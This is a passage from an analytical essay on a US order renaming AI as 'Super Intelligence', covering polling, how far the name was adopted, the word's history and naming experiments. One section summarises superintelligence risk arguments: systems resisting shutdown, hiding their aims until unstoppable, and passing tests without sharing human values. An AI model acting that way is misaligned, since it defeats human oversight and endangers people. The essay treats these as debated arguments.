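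Other countries offer a rough check on whether the name has a steady effect on fear. Gallup polled 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults felt positive about AI than negative, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Many languages translate the English name directly, as Spanish does with *inteligencia artificial*. If the name were a strong cause of fear, speakers of those languages should be more afraid than they are. The check isn't decisive, because "artificial" may sound friendlier in some of those languages. In the same research, people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West," according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

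### Reasons in people's own words

Asking worried people for their reasons is a more direct approach. In the Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern is losing his job, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7." His fear does depend on an image, but the image is of a particular highway and his own line of work. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the same reporters that the president was letting AI companies do whatever they want.

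None of these reasons is a complaint about the words "artificial intelligence". On its own, this is weak evidence that the name doesn't cause fear, since pollsters who offer a list of worries rarely include the name. Open-ended questions are a fairer test because people can raise whatever they like. For *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center asked people to explain in their own words what made them more concerned or more excited about AI. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. Researchers could test Kratsios's premise by searching such answers for complaints about the name.

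Even if no one complained about the name "AI", it could still contribute to people's fears, because people are often unaware of what influences them. Few shoppers would say they chose a coffee for its packaging, but companies still spend heavily on packaging.

### How much worry the name could account for

Kratsios's case is strongest for people who know little about AI. In March, 34% of Americans said they knew "just some" about it and 19% "hardly anything", according to trend figures in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Much of what "AI" means to them could come from the word "artificial" and a few film villains they remember.

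Many people's fears about AI are also weakly held. Jain reports that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause human extinction. People who say extinction is likely but rarely think about it may be repeating something they half remember, and a change in the public mood about AI might be enough to change their answer. But this also makes the rename less useful, because a fear that people rarely think about probably does little to keep them from using AI.

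Two surveys allow a rough estimate of how much unfamiliarity could matter. The Rutgers figure implies that about 28% of adults have never used a major AI tool. In YouGov's March poll, about 61% of non-users expected AI to harm society, against 47% of all adults, which would mean about 42% of users did. If every non-user became as relaxed as the average user, the national figure would fall from 47% to 42%. Combining the surveys like this is crude, and the name may also add to the worry of people who do use AI. But a new name would have to remove the whole difference between users and non-users to lower the national figure by those five points, and part of that difference probably exists because people who dislike AI avoid it.

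## Whether people and institutions adopted the new name

A new name can only calm people who hear or use it. By early December, ten weeks after Trump signed the renaming order, most federal officials and a few technology companies were saying "SI", but there was little sign that the public had adopted it.

### The public

YouGov asked Americans about the two names in the week of the signing. Fifty-three percent considered "artificial intelligence" the better term for the technology and 9% preferred "super intelligence", according to Lawler. The other 38% favored neither.

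The poll was taken only days after Trump announced the name at the United Nations, so many respondents were probably seeing it for the first time, and a familiar term has an advantage in such a comparison. Someone can also think a name is worse, because it is inaccurate or silly, and still find it less frightening. But 9% is a poor start for a name meant to win people over.

The new name can't have been very popular even among Republicans. Roughly three in ten American adults call themselves Republicans, so if everyone who preferred "super intelligence" was a Republican, which is unlikely, about 30% of Republicans preferred it. The rest of the president's party preferred the old name or didn't mind.

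Two months later, people were still searching under the old name. Harry Enten, a data analyst at CNN, compared Google searches over the previous month and found that "artificial intelligence" led in all 50 states, including those Trump won most easily, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026). Searches are a rough guide to adoption, because people type whatever they expect to bring up results. Enten's comparison also shows only which term led, not by how much. If anything, it overstates use of the new name, since some people who searched for "super intelligence" must have been looking for coverage of the argument over it.

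### The federal government

Trump has the most control over what his own officials write. The State Department moved first, telling diplomats to change "all references" to the old name before any order required it. In December, Giella found officials "mostly compliant" across the executive branch, but several of the largest agencies were still using both names.

The State Department's web page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the international supply chain for AI, introduced it as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects had "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS). In both cases officials put the new name at the top, where a superior or a journalist would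 look first, and left older or more technical material unchanged.

The new name is adopted more easily in the titles of new bodies and programs than in places where it must replace an old title. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and how the government should respond, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Reporters who would never otherwise write "Super Intelligence" have to use it to name the force, as TechRadar did in a paragraph that otherwise used "AI". Each new task force, award or school competition with the term in its title exposes the public to it again, though the person using it usually explains that it means AI.

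When Trump signed the order, the Pentagon had more to relabel than most departments, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, says the government has adopted the new term even though some experts call it more aspirational than accurate. Military staff also have a practical reason to avoid the term in detailed work. It covers both a simple program that sorts drone footage and the most advanced model the Pentagon can buy, so anyone who needs to tell them apart will use a narrower description.

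White House staff were still saying "artificial intelligence" on 8 October, when Trump called anyone who used the term "THE ENEMY", according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). Trump also described the new name as widely accepted, according to the South Korean news report *AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크* (문, 2026), about a week after YouGov found that 9% of Americans preferred it.

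The White House retitled AI.gov within five days of the post. Staff may already have been working on the change, but the timing suggests that people who work for the president act when he is irritated.

### What the president cannot rename

Although an executive order can change the wording of press releases, only Congress can amend the statutory definition of "artificial intelligence". The order uses that definition to define SI, so officials still have to consult it to determine whether a program counts as SI.

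Suppose an agency wants to regulate software that screens benefits applications, under a statute that refers to "artificial intelligence". The agency must show that the software is artificial intelligence in the statute's sense. Its lawyers and any judge who reviews the rule will have to quote the old term, whatever the order says about not acknowledging it. The agency can still announce the rule as a measure on SI, so the public would mostly see the new name while the old one survived in the legal text. That is roughly the division Kratsios would want if he had to choose.

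To go further, Trump needs Congress to pass something like the draft legislation he asked Kratsios to write. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed in a 1 December post that Giella quotes that Congress would not call AI "SI" from next year. He made an exception for the most advanced language models, if they are close to superintelligence or have reached it. One representative can't speak for Congress, but even if his colleagues adopted his exception, it would be awkward for the White House, because they would be using the president's term only for the systems that people have most reason to fear.

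### Companies

Elon Musk has gone furthest among the technology executives in adopting the new name. In early October, he announced that he would rename SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his rocket company, as SpaceXSI, according to Hendrix. SpaceX also switched from "AI" to "SI" in its third-quarter report, as 문 notes. Tesla, Musk's car company, used "SI" in a product heading in its third-quarter filing and warned that spending on SI and other software would reduce profits for now. Musk was less consistent when he told Tesla's investors on 21 October that its humanoid robots weren't yet using any advanced "AI or SI", which could suggest that the two were different things.

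It is doubtful that Mark Zuckerberg adopted the new name. He talked about "personal superintelligence" on Meta's earnings call the same day, and some reports counted this as a switch to Trump's vocabulary. But Meta had published his vision of personal superintelligence on 30 July 2025, more than a year before the order, as EconoTimes explained in *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (2026). Zuckerberg was also describing something Meta hopes to give people, whereas under the order, Meta's existing software for choosing which posts to show would already be Super Intelligence.

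Executives at other large companies still said "AI" when they spoke to investors. Andy Jassy of Amazon said it more than a dozen times in his opening remarks, according to CNBC figures that EconoTimes cites. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, also used "AI", although he had signed the White House accord on "Super Intelligence" a month earlier. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said "AI" on his earnings call but signed a letter to shareholders that used "SI" eight times, including in a passage about Microsoft entering the SI era.

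Executives seem to choose the word to suit the audience. Some AI companies' representatives told Lawler at the start of October that they planned to say "SI" when they met the president or worked with the federal government. Others didn't expect the term to catch on outside those settings. A Washington lobbyist similarly predicted in *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP on eNCA, that companies would use the term "when it has to be used", because insisting on "AI" "isn't a fight you need to pick."

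Adoption at White House meetings and on earnings calls does little to help Kratsios, because worried members of the public don't attend the meetings and probably don't listen to the calls. They learn what the technology is called from their employers, their phones and the companies whose products they use. OpenAI has the old abbreviation in its name, and the order doesn't require the company to change it. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, told AFP that the old name became popular as the abbreviation "AI", which people associate with the rapid growth of companies such as OpenAI. People hear the abbreviation more often as those companies sell more.

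Some scientists never liked the old name either. The economist Herbert Simon, who helped found the field, wrote in 1969 that it seemed to be here to stay and that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it." Simon's advice would suit Kratsios's purpose, because if people came to trust the technology, "artificial intelligence" would gradually sound better and nobody would have to learn a new term.

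### Journalists and states

Trump can't make journalists say "SI", but he has complained when they don't. On 28 November, he objected to Shannon Bream, who presents *Fox News Sunday*, repeatedly saying "artificial intelligence". He claimed that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory, writing "Like me, he likes ACCURACY in language!", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026). The SEC regulates the stock and bond markets and has little or no power over broadcasters. It has more influence over listed companies, whose financial reports it oversees, but it wasn't clear how it could require them to use the term either.

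Trump soon extended his complaint to Fox News as a whole and, as in October, to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to EconoTimes. Both have many conservatives in their audiences. If they keep saying "AI", even the Americans most inclined to follow the president will keep hearing the old name.

Trump couldn't make other governments adopt the new name. News outlets in Britain, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all used "AI" in their headlines about the rename. They had little choice, because readers wouldn't have known what "SI" meant.

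The clearest refusal came from California, where many of the leading AI companies are based. On 30 September, the day after Trump signed his order, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order under which state agencies will keep saying "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government." Combs (2026), in *Typos and anger*, treated Newsom's refusal as a main part of the early opposition. A company that deals with both governments may now have to write "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in state ones.

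Newsom also called the rebrand "bullshit" and said it should "scare the hell out of everybody", according to IBTimes UK's *Newsom Fires Back at Trump's AI Rebrand* (2026). Kratsios's claim doesn't account for this sort of response. Trump's opponents can repeat the new name as a reason to be afraid, and people who hear it from them will learn the warning along with the name.

### The Gulf of America

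Trump had already tried a similar renaming in January 2025, when he ordered the federal government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". The Associated Press refused to adopt the name, which angered him. According to a source who compared the two renamings for Lawler, many, though not all, oil executives adopted it, and they used it inside their companies as well as in public. Those executives went further than the AI companies' representatives were promising to go in October.

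The Gulf was also easier to rename. The federal government keeps an official database of place names, and mapmakers use it. When officials changed the entry, Google and Apple changed the label on their maps for users in the United States, so millions of people saw the new name without choosing to. Technologies have no such database, so Trump would have to persuade app makers, employers, teachers and news editors separately, and most of them have no reason to switch.

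### If mainly Republicans adopt it

The new name could still spread among the president's supporters while his opponents avoid it. It would then mostly reach people who already tend to worry less about AI, not those Kratsios most needs to reassure. In a July survey of 1,110 adult citizens, YouGov found Republicans more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect it to be good for society. The September poll by AP and NORC found Republicans less likely than Democrats to think AI was developing too fast.

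More than half of Republicans did think so, so partisan adoption could still reassure a large group. But it would do nothing for the most worried part of the country, and could make people there more worried. People who associate the name with Trump will probably judge it by their opinion of him, which is poor on AI. In a Quinnipiac poll that eNCA cites, 25% of voters were satisfied with his approach to AI and 58% were dissatisfied. Enten put approval of his handling of AI at 30% in late November.

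Partisan adoption could also make the rename look more successful than it is. If pollsters compared people who say "SI" with people who say "AI", they would probably find the first group calmer even if the name had no effect, because the people who adopted it were less worried to begin with.

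## What "superintelligence" meant before the government adopted it

Even if Americans adopt the new name, it will calm them only if it has better associations than "AI" does. Within hours of Trump's UN speech, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called the name "an existing term of art". For decades, people writing about superintelligence had mostly discussed machines that could make human workers unnecessary and might also make humans extinct.

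### The ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, had the central idea before the word "superintelligence" was common. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined people building a machine good enough to design a better one, and thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". The result could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

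Good mentioned both jobs and safety in a few lines he wrote 67 years before the rename. These are the two worries that Kratsios reportedly hoped the new name would calm.

Good gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

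Good began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so a defender of the new name can find some optimism in the founding text. But in autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "extinction" would have been a better word than "survival".

Good already expected unemployment in 1965. He thought the main machines would design simpler robots efficient enough to put people out of work. The machines would then have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the trouble their existence had caused.

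Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew. The name "Super Intelligence" descends from Good's work, so it is an odd replacement for "AI" if part of the problem with "AI" is its association with film villains.

### Bostrom's definition

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, did the most to popularize the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

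*What is AI superintelligence?*, an explainer from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, describes a scale on which Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind rate an AI system's skill separately from its breadth. A superintelligence would be both superhuman and general. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it is highly skilled only at chess. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is superhuman but also narrow. In 2024 the researchers rated the language models behind ChatGPT as general but only "emerging" in skill. AI has improved enormously since then, but the scale still helps explain what "superintelligence" means.

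Under the renaming order, all three systems count as Super Intelligence, including a chess computer from the 1990s. Bostrom's definition excludes all three.

Bostrom also asked how fast a machine might improve once it could work on its own design. He wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of it, the effort grows with the system's own intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. But if recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence does, the system improves only at a steady pace. Good had treated the explosion as unquestionable, but in Bostrom's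 fraction it depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, which researchers can only find out by doing the research.

### Why these writers expect a catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom argued that superintelligence posed such a risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, made the case more bluntly in 2025 in a bestseller called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their reasoning and Bostrom's overlap enough to set out together:

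1. Developers build a system that is better than people at AI research, and it helps to produce systems far more capable than any person.
2. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. Developers can't yet choose a system's aims reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers grow modern AI through training instead of writing it line by line, so its aims may differ from the behavior that they rewarded.
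4. Almost any aim gives a system reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing the aim. A machine that wants to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none at all if somebody switches it off.
5. A system that can outthink people could behave well while it is weak and act on its real aims once nobody can stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the third step by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar gave them energy. Their descendants then invented sweeteners that taste sweet but provide no energy. Nobody looking only at what natural selection favored would have predicted those sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in a similar position.

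None of the steps requires the machine to hate anyone. In the standard illustration, somebody tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the planet into paperclips, including the people. An explainer from ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, retells the story and points out that the people were in the way.

Bostrom treated catastrophe as a plausible default and spent much of his book on ways to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods, and they want governments to agree to stop developing it.

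Machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to this reasoning in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They pointed out that developers can read and change every number inside an AI system, which no parent or employer can do with a human brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly toward the behavior developers want. Modern systems also learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they pick up human ideas of right and wrong early on. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

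Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. Training rewards behavior that looks good to the people or programs grading it, and a system that cares about people may behave just like one that has learned to pass the tests. This is a good reason not to treat a friendly chatbot as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that any particular system has hidden aims. I don't think either side's evidence settles how a far more capable system would behave.

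Kratsios's argument depends more on what people associate with the word than on whether Bostrom was right. Naming every AI system after the thing people fear is a strange way to reassure them, even for someone who sides with Belrose and Pope and may see the fear as a mistaken one that a government should calm.

### A definition that also covers desk jobs

The older meaning is just as unlikely to ease fears about jobs. A desk job consists of mental tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, reads invoices, spots errors, applies tax rules and explains the results to a client. A system much better than people at nearly every mental task could do all of this and nearly every other desk job.

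Companies already define a less extreme goal, artificial general intelligence, by its effect on work. OpenAI's 2018 charter described it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is the name for AI more capable than that.

An AI that can do a job won't necessarily take it. Economists point out that people can keep working alongside someone who is better at everything, because that person's time is limited. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him. Similarly, companies might reserve scarce computing power for drug research and leave bookkeeping to people.

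This is a fair reason to doubt that everyone would be out of work, but it is less reassuring about pay. If a company could buy the computing power to do an hour's bookkeeping for $2 (an invented figure), it would have little reason to pay a person much more than that for the same work. A bookkeeper could keep her job and still not earn enough to live on.

### The hopeful use of the word

Technology companies have used "superintelligence" to describe what they promise to build. In June 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded the company Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg described "personal superintelligence" as AI that would help each person pursue their own goals, create things and be a better friend. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of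 Microsoft's consumer AI division, wrote that his team would pursue "humanist superintelligence".

The technology's sellers put a reassuring adjective before "superintelligence", such as "personal", "safe" or "humanist", evidently because they thought the word wasn't attractive enough by itself. The White House adopted the term without any of these adjectives, so Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) is only partly right to describe it as the name the sellers prefer.

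The companies' hopeful texts also mention the fears. Zuckerberg warned in his letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He contrasted his plan with those of unnamed rivals, who he wrote wanted to use it for "automating all valuable work" while people lived on a dole. Sutskever was gloomier before he started his company. In July 2023, he and his colleague Jan Leike announced an OpenAI team to work on controlling superintelligence, which they warned "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

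Still, these companies' use of the word gives defenders of the new name some support. The companies compete for customers and staff, so they are unlikely to use a word that drives both away. But an engineer who joins Safe Superintelligence already finds the idea exciting, and Kratsios needs the word to reassure people who don't.

### The campaign to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, eleven months before the renaming order, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The statement's signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

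They define superintelligence much as Bostrom did, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The short introduction lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to possible extinction, so here too the word represents fears about both jobs and safety.

More than 100,000 people signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed too. Some of the president's supporters may therefore have first heard of superintelligence from people they trust who think the government should forbid it.

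Alongside its campaign, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation, and 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI.

The institute campaigns for restrictions, and a pollster with other aims might have offered respondents different answers. It is also easy to agree with a condition such as "until it is proven safe". But 5% is so low that different wording would probably not turn it into a majority. The survey is less useful for judging the new name, because the headline question was about "superhuman" AI. It shows that Americans dislike the idea when someone describes it to them, but it doesn't show that the word "superintelligence"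 brings the idea to mind.

### Trump's "too super" and Wang's warning

Trump announced the new name at the UN the day after he dismissed the danger most closely associated with it. On 21 September, he mocked people who had predicted that everyone would soon be dead and insisted that robots would not attack anybody, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). In his UN speech, he promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

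By mid-October Trump was qualifying the name himself. RT's *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026), a 15 October report from the Russian state broadcaster, quotes him as warning that the technology could become too super and that this needed watching. His similar remark on 4 December, which Giella quotes, therefore repeated an earlier line and was not a slip.

The joke works only if "super" means powerful, because being "too super" isn't a worry if the word means very good. A president's promise to be careful may reassure some listeners, as a defender of the name could point out. But their reassurance comes from the promise, which the name made necessary.

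Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in its older sense on 22 November. Levent Alpoge of Anthropic had just announced that he had guided the company's AI model Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang wrote that superintelligence was coming soon, and that the proof, if mathematicians verified it, might open an era of AI for which people weren't prepared. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", a newer name for Good's intelligence explosion, or a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

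Wang wasn't commenting on the rename, and he had some hope. He criticized people in the industry for portraying superintelligence as inevitable, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and wanted technology that would give all people more agency. But although the company he works for has done more than most to make the word sound friendly, he used it in a stark warning. Giella's December article included both that warning and Trump's "too super" remark, so people who read it to learn what the government's new name meant also read that people might lose control of superintelligence.

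### Reactions from people who know the older meaning

Safety researchers' arguments could justify either welcoming the rename or objecting to it. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might be glad that the government has replaced a mild, familiar name with one that describes what the leading companies say they want to build. The same person might be dismayed that officials now apply the word to spam filters, because campaigners need a separate word for the systems they want to stop.

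That practical problem already came up in early December, when Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In the older sense of the word, the ban would apply to systems far beyond human ability, but in the executive branch's sense it would cover every program that recommends a film. An opponent could use the confusion to make Sanders's proposal sound absurd. Ted Lieu's promise to keep "SI" for the most advanced models would avoid this, but only in Congress.

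Tech Times UK raised the clash of meanings the day after the UN speech, in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026). Steven Cash, who writes for a group of former national security officials, objects instead in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (2026) that Trump is adopting language, already common among the technology elite, that describes AI less as a tool than as an emerging intelligence that may surpass people.

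Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, was more favorable. He told Giella that the term reflects the industry's existing move from specialized programs toward more versatile systems. This is probably the best defense of the name's accuracy, because a name that describes where AI is heading doesn't require today's simplest programs to be superintelligent. But Zidkia also said that computer code could "replace and eventually surpass" human cognitive abilities, which would do little to comfort a worried office worker.

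### What most people hear

Most Americans have probably never read Good or Bostrom, so many of them may hear only the friendly, everyday sense of "super". This is the best reply to everything above, and the word "supercomputer" supports it. Few people are afraid of supercomputers, although the name implies that they are far more powerful than ordinary computers.

The comparison with supercomputers helps Kratsios up to a point. People don't mind a machine that is better at arithmetic, because hardly anyone earns a living by arithmetic alone or takes much pride in it. But many people earn their living by their intelligence, so "Super Intelligence" invites listeners to compare themselves with the machine in a way that "supercomputer" doesn't.

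There is very little direct evidence of what the public takes the new name to mean. YouGov's poll measured which name people thought was better, not what they understood by it. The Future of Life Institute's survey described the technology to people first. A useful survey would show people the words "Super Intelligence" with no explanation and ask what came to mind. Kratsios's case would be much stronger if most of them mentioned a clever assistant or a helpful robot, and much weaker if they mentioned machines taking over.

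Some indirect evidence suggests that people who don't know the older meaning may soon learn it. "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same, and even the headline of Giella's December article uses the single word for Trump's rebrand. Anyone who looks the term up is likely to find an explainer. The ADM+S Centre's explainer has the question "Could it destroy humanity?" in its full title, and ICAEW's includes the paperclip example. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* is presented to general readers as an account of what the term "actually means".

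The new name could also raise worry overall even if most people never learn the technical sense. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fifth of Americans know that sense, and that hearing the name raises the share of them who are worried by ten percentage points. Among everyone else, the share falls by two points because "super" sounds friendly. Worry would then rise by 0.4 points nationally, since the smaller group adds two points and the larger group subtracts only 1.6. A slightly stronger friendly effect would reverse the result. So even if most of the public has never heard of Bostrom, Kratsios is right only if the friendly sound of "super" reassures enough people who are new to the name to outweigh the added worry among those who know the technical sense.

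## What experiments and earlier renamings show

Kratsios's prediction would fail if most Americans adopted the new name and preferred it to the old one but worried about AI as much as before. Researchers can test whether the name affects worry with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly divide people into two groups and ask both a question that is identical except for the name. Any reliable difference in the answers is then a wording effect.

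No published experiment seems to compare "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the nearest thing, an October poll in which over half of US voters opposed companies building "superintelligent" AI. No second group answered the same question about "AI", so the poll can't show how much of that opposition came from the word. The next best evidence comes from experiments with other names for AI, public issues that have two names, and earlier attempts to rename something people feared.

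### Other names for AI

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiments, which give Kratsios some support. In the first, 397 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, each rated one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence". The term affected people's impressions. On a five-point scale, they rated the capability of "artificial intelligence" at 4.01 and that of a "sophisticated statistical model" at 3.44. They rated how easily humans could control a "computer" at 4.22, compared with 3.52 for "artificial intelligence".

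The same people then compared the machine with a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The name had no significant effect on their ratings. No term's estimated rating differed from that of "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points, while the ratings of different tasks differed by up to 1.8. Someone who fears losing a job to AI is making a similar comparison, so this result counts against the part of Kratsios's claim about jobs. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison hid some of the effect by leading people to think of every machine simply as "not a human".

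In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker named Chris. In one version, Chris works in a factory and is told which machine part to check. In the other, Chris works in customer service, and the system judges his performance from recordings of his calls. Each participant read that one of six kinds of system, or a human manager, made the decision. They then rated how far they trusted it to do this well, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely):

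| Who or what decides | Judging Chris's performance | Assigning Chris a task |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the system judged Chris's performance, people trusted it least if it was called "artificial intelligence." Trust was about one standard deviation lower than for "sophisticated statistical model," a large difference for a change of name. This is the best experimental evidence that the term "artificial intelligence" itself reduces trust somewhat.

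But no name was best for both tasks. The "statistical model" was the most trusted system for judging Chris's performance and the least trusted for assigning him work. The task also affected trust more than the name did. People trusted "artificial intelligence" 2.46 points more when it assigned work than when it judged performance, about twice the largest gap between any two names.

The names that improved trust also give little reason to expect much from "Super Intelligence". People trusted only an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" significantly more than "artificial intelligence" to judge Chris, and participants in the first experiment had rated all three as less capable than AI, though "robot" only slightly so. "Super Intelligence" suggests something more capable than AI. A defender could answer that "sophisticated" is also a flattering word, and it evidently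 didn't stop people from trusting the statistical model.

Each average in the table comes from only 40 to 48 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The participants also knew almost nothing about the system except its name, and Langer and colleagues expect names to matter less when people know more about a system. The experiments took place before ChatGPT existed, and Americans in late 2026 know much more about AI than those participants knew about the system that judged Chris.

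Later researchers looked at whole descriptions of AI. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people which of two made-up products they would be more likely to trust. Humanlike wording seemed to affect trust more in combination with certain types of product than by itself. In an older survey experiment, GovAI, an AI policy research group, asked Americans whether the technology needs careful management. Whether the question mentioned "AI", "robots" or both made no difference to their answers.

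The newest experiment measured opinions close to the ones Kratsios wants to change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The survey covered 13 opinions, including whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers and whether safety testing works. For 12 of them, the evidence favored little or no difference between humanlike and plain wording, and for the other it was inconclusive.

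A separate group of 97 people read articles about AI's dangers, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. They became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of such evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if the articles had changed people's views as if they hadn't. The evidence on the replacement of human workers pointed the other way, with the data seven times as likely if the articles had no effect.

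Reading several pages of frightening material barely changed what people expected to happen to jobs, though the articles were mainly about catastrophe. A two-word name would probably not do much better. Hou and colleagues point out that wording could still affect people gradually through repeated exposure, or have an effect too small for their sample to detect. The gradual effect is the new name's best remaining chance of easing fears, since the White House intends people to hear it for years.

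### "Global warming" and "climate change"

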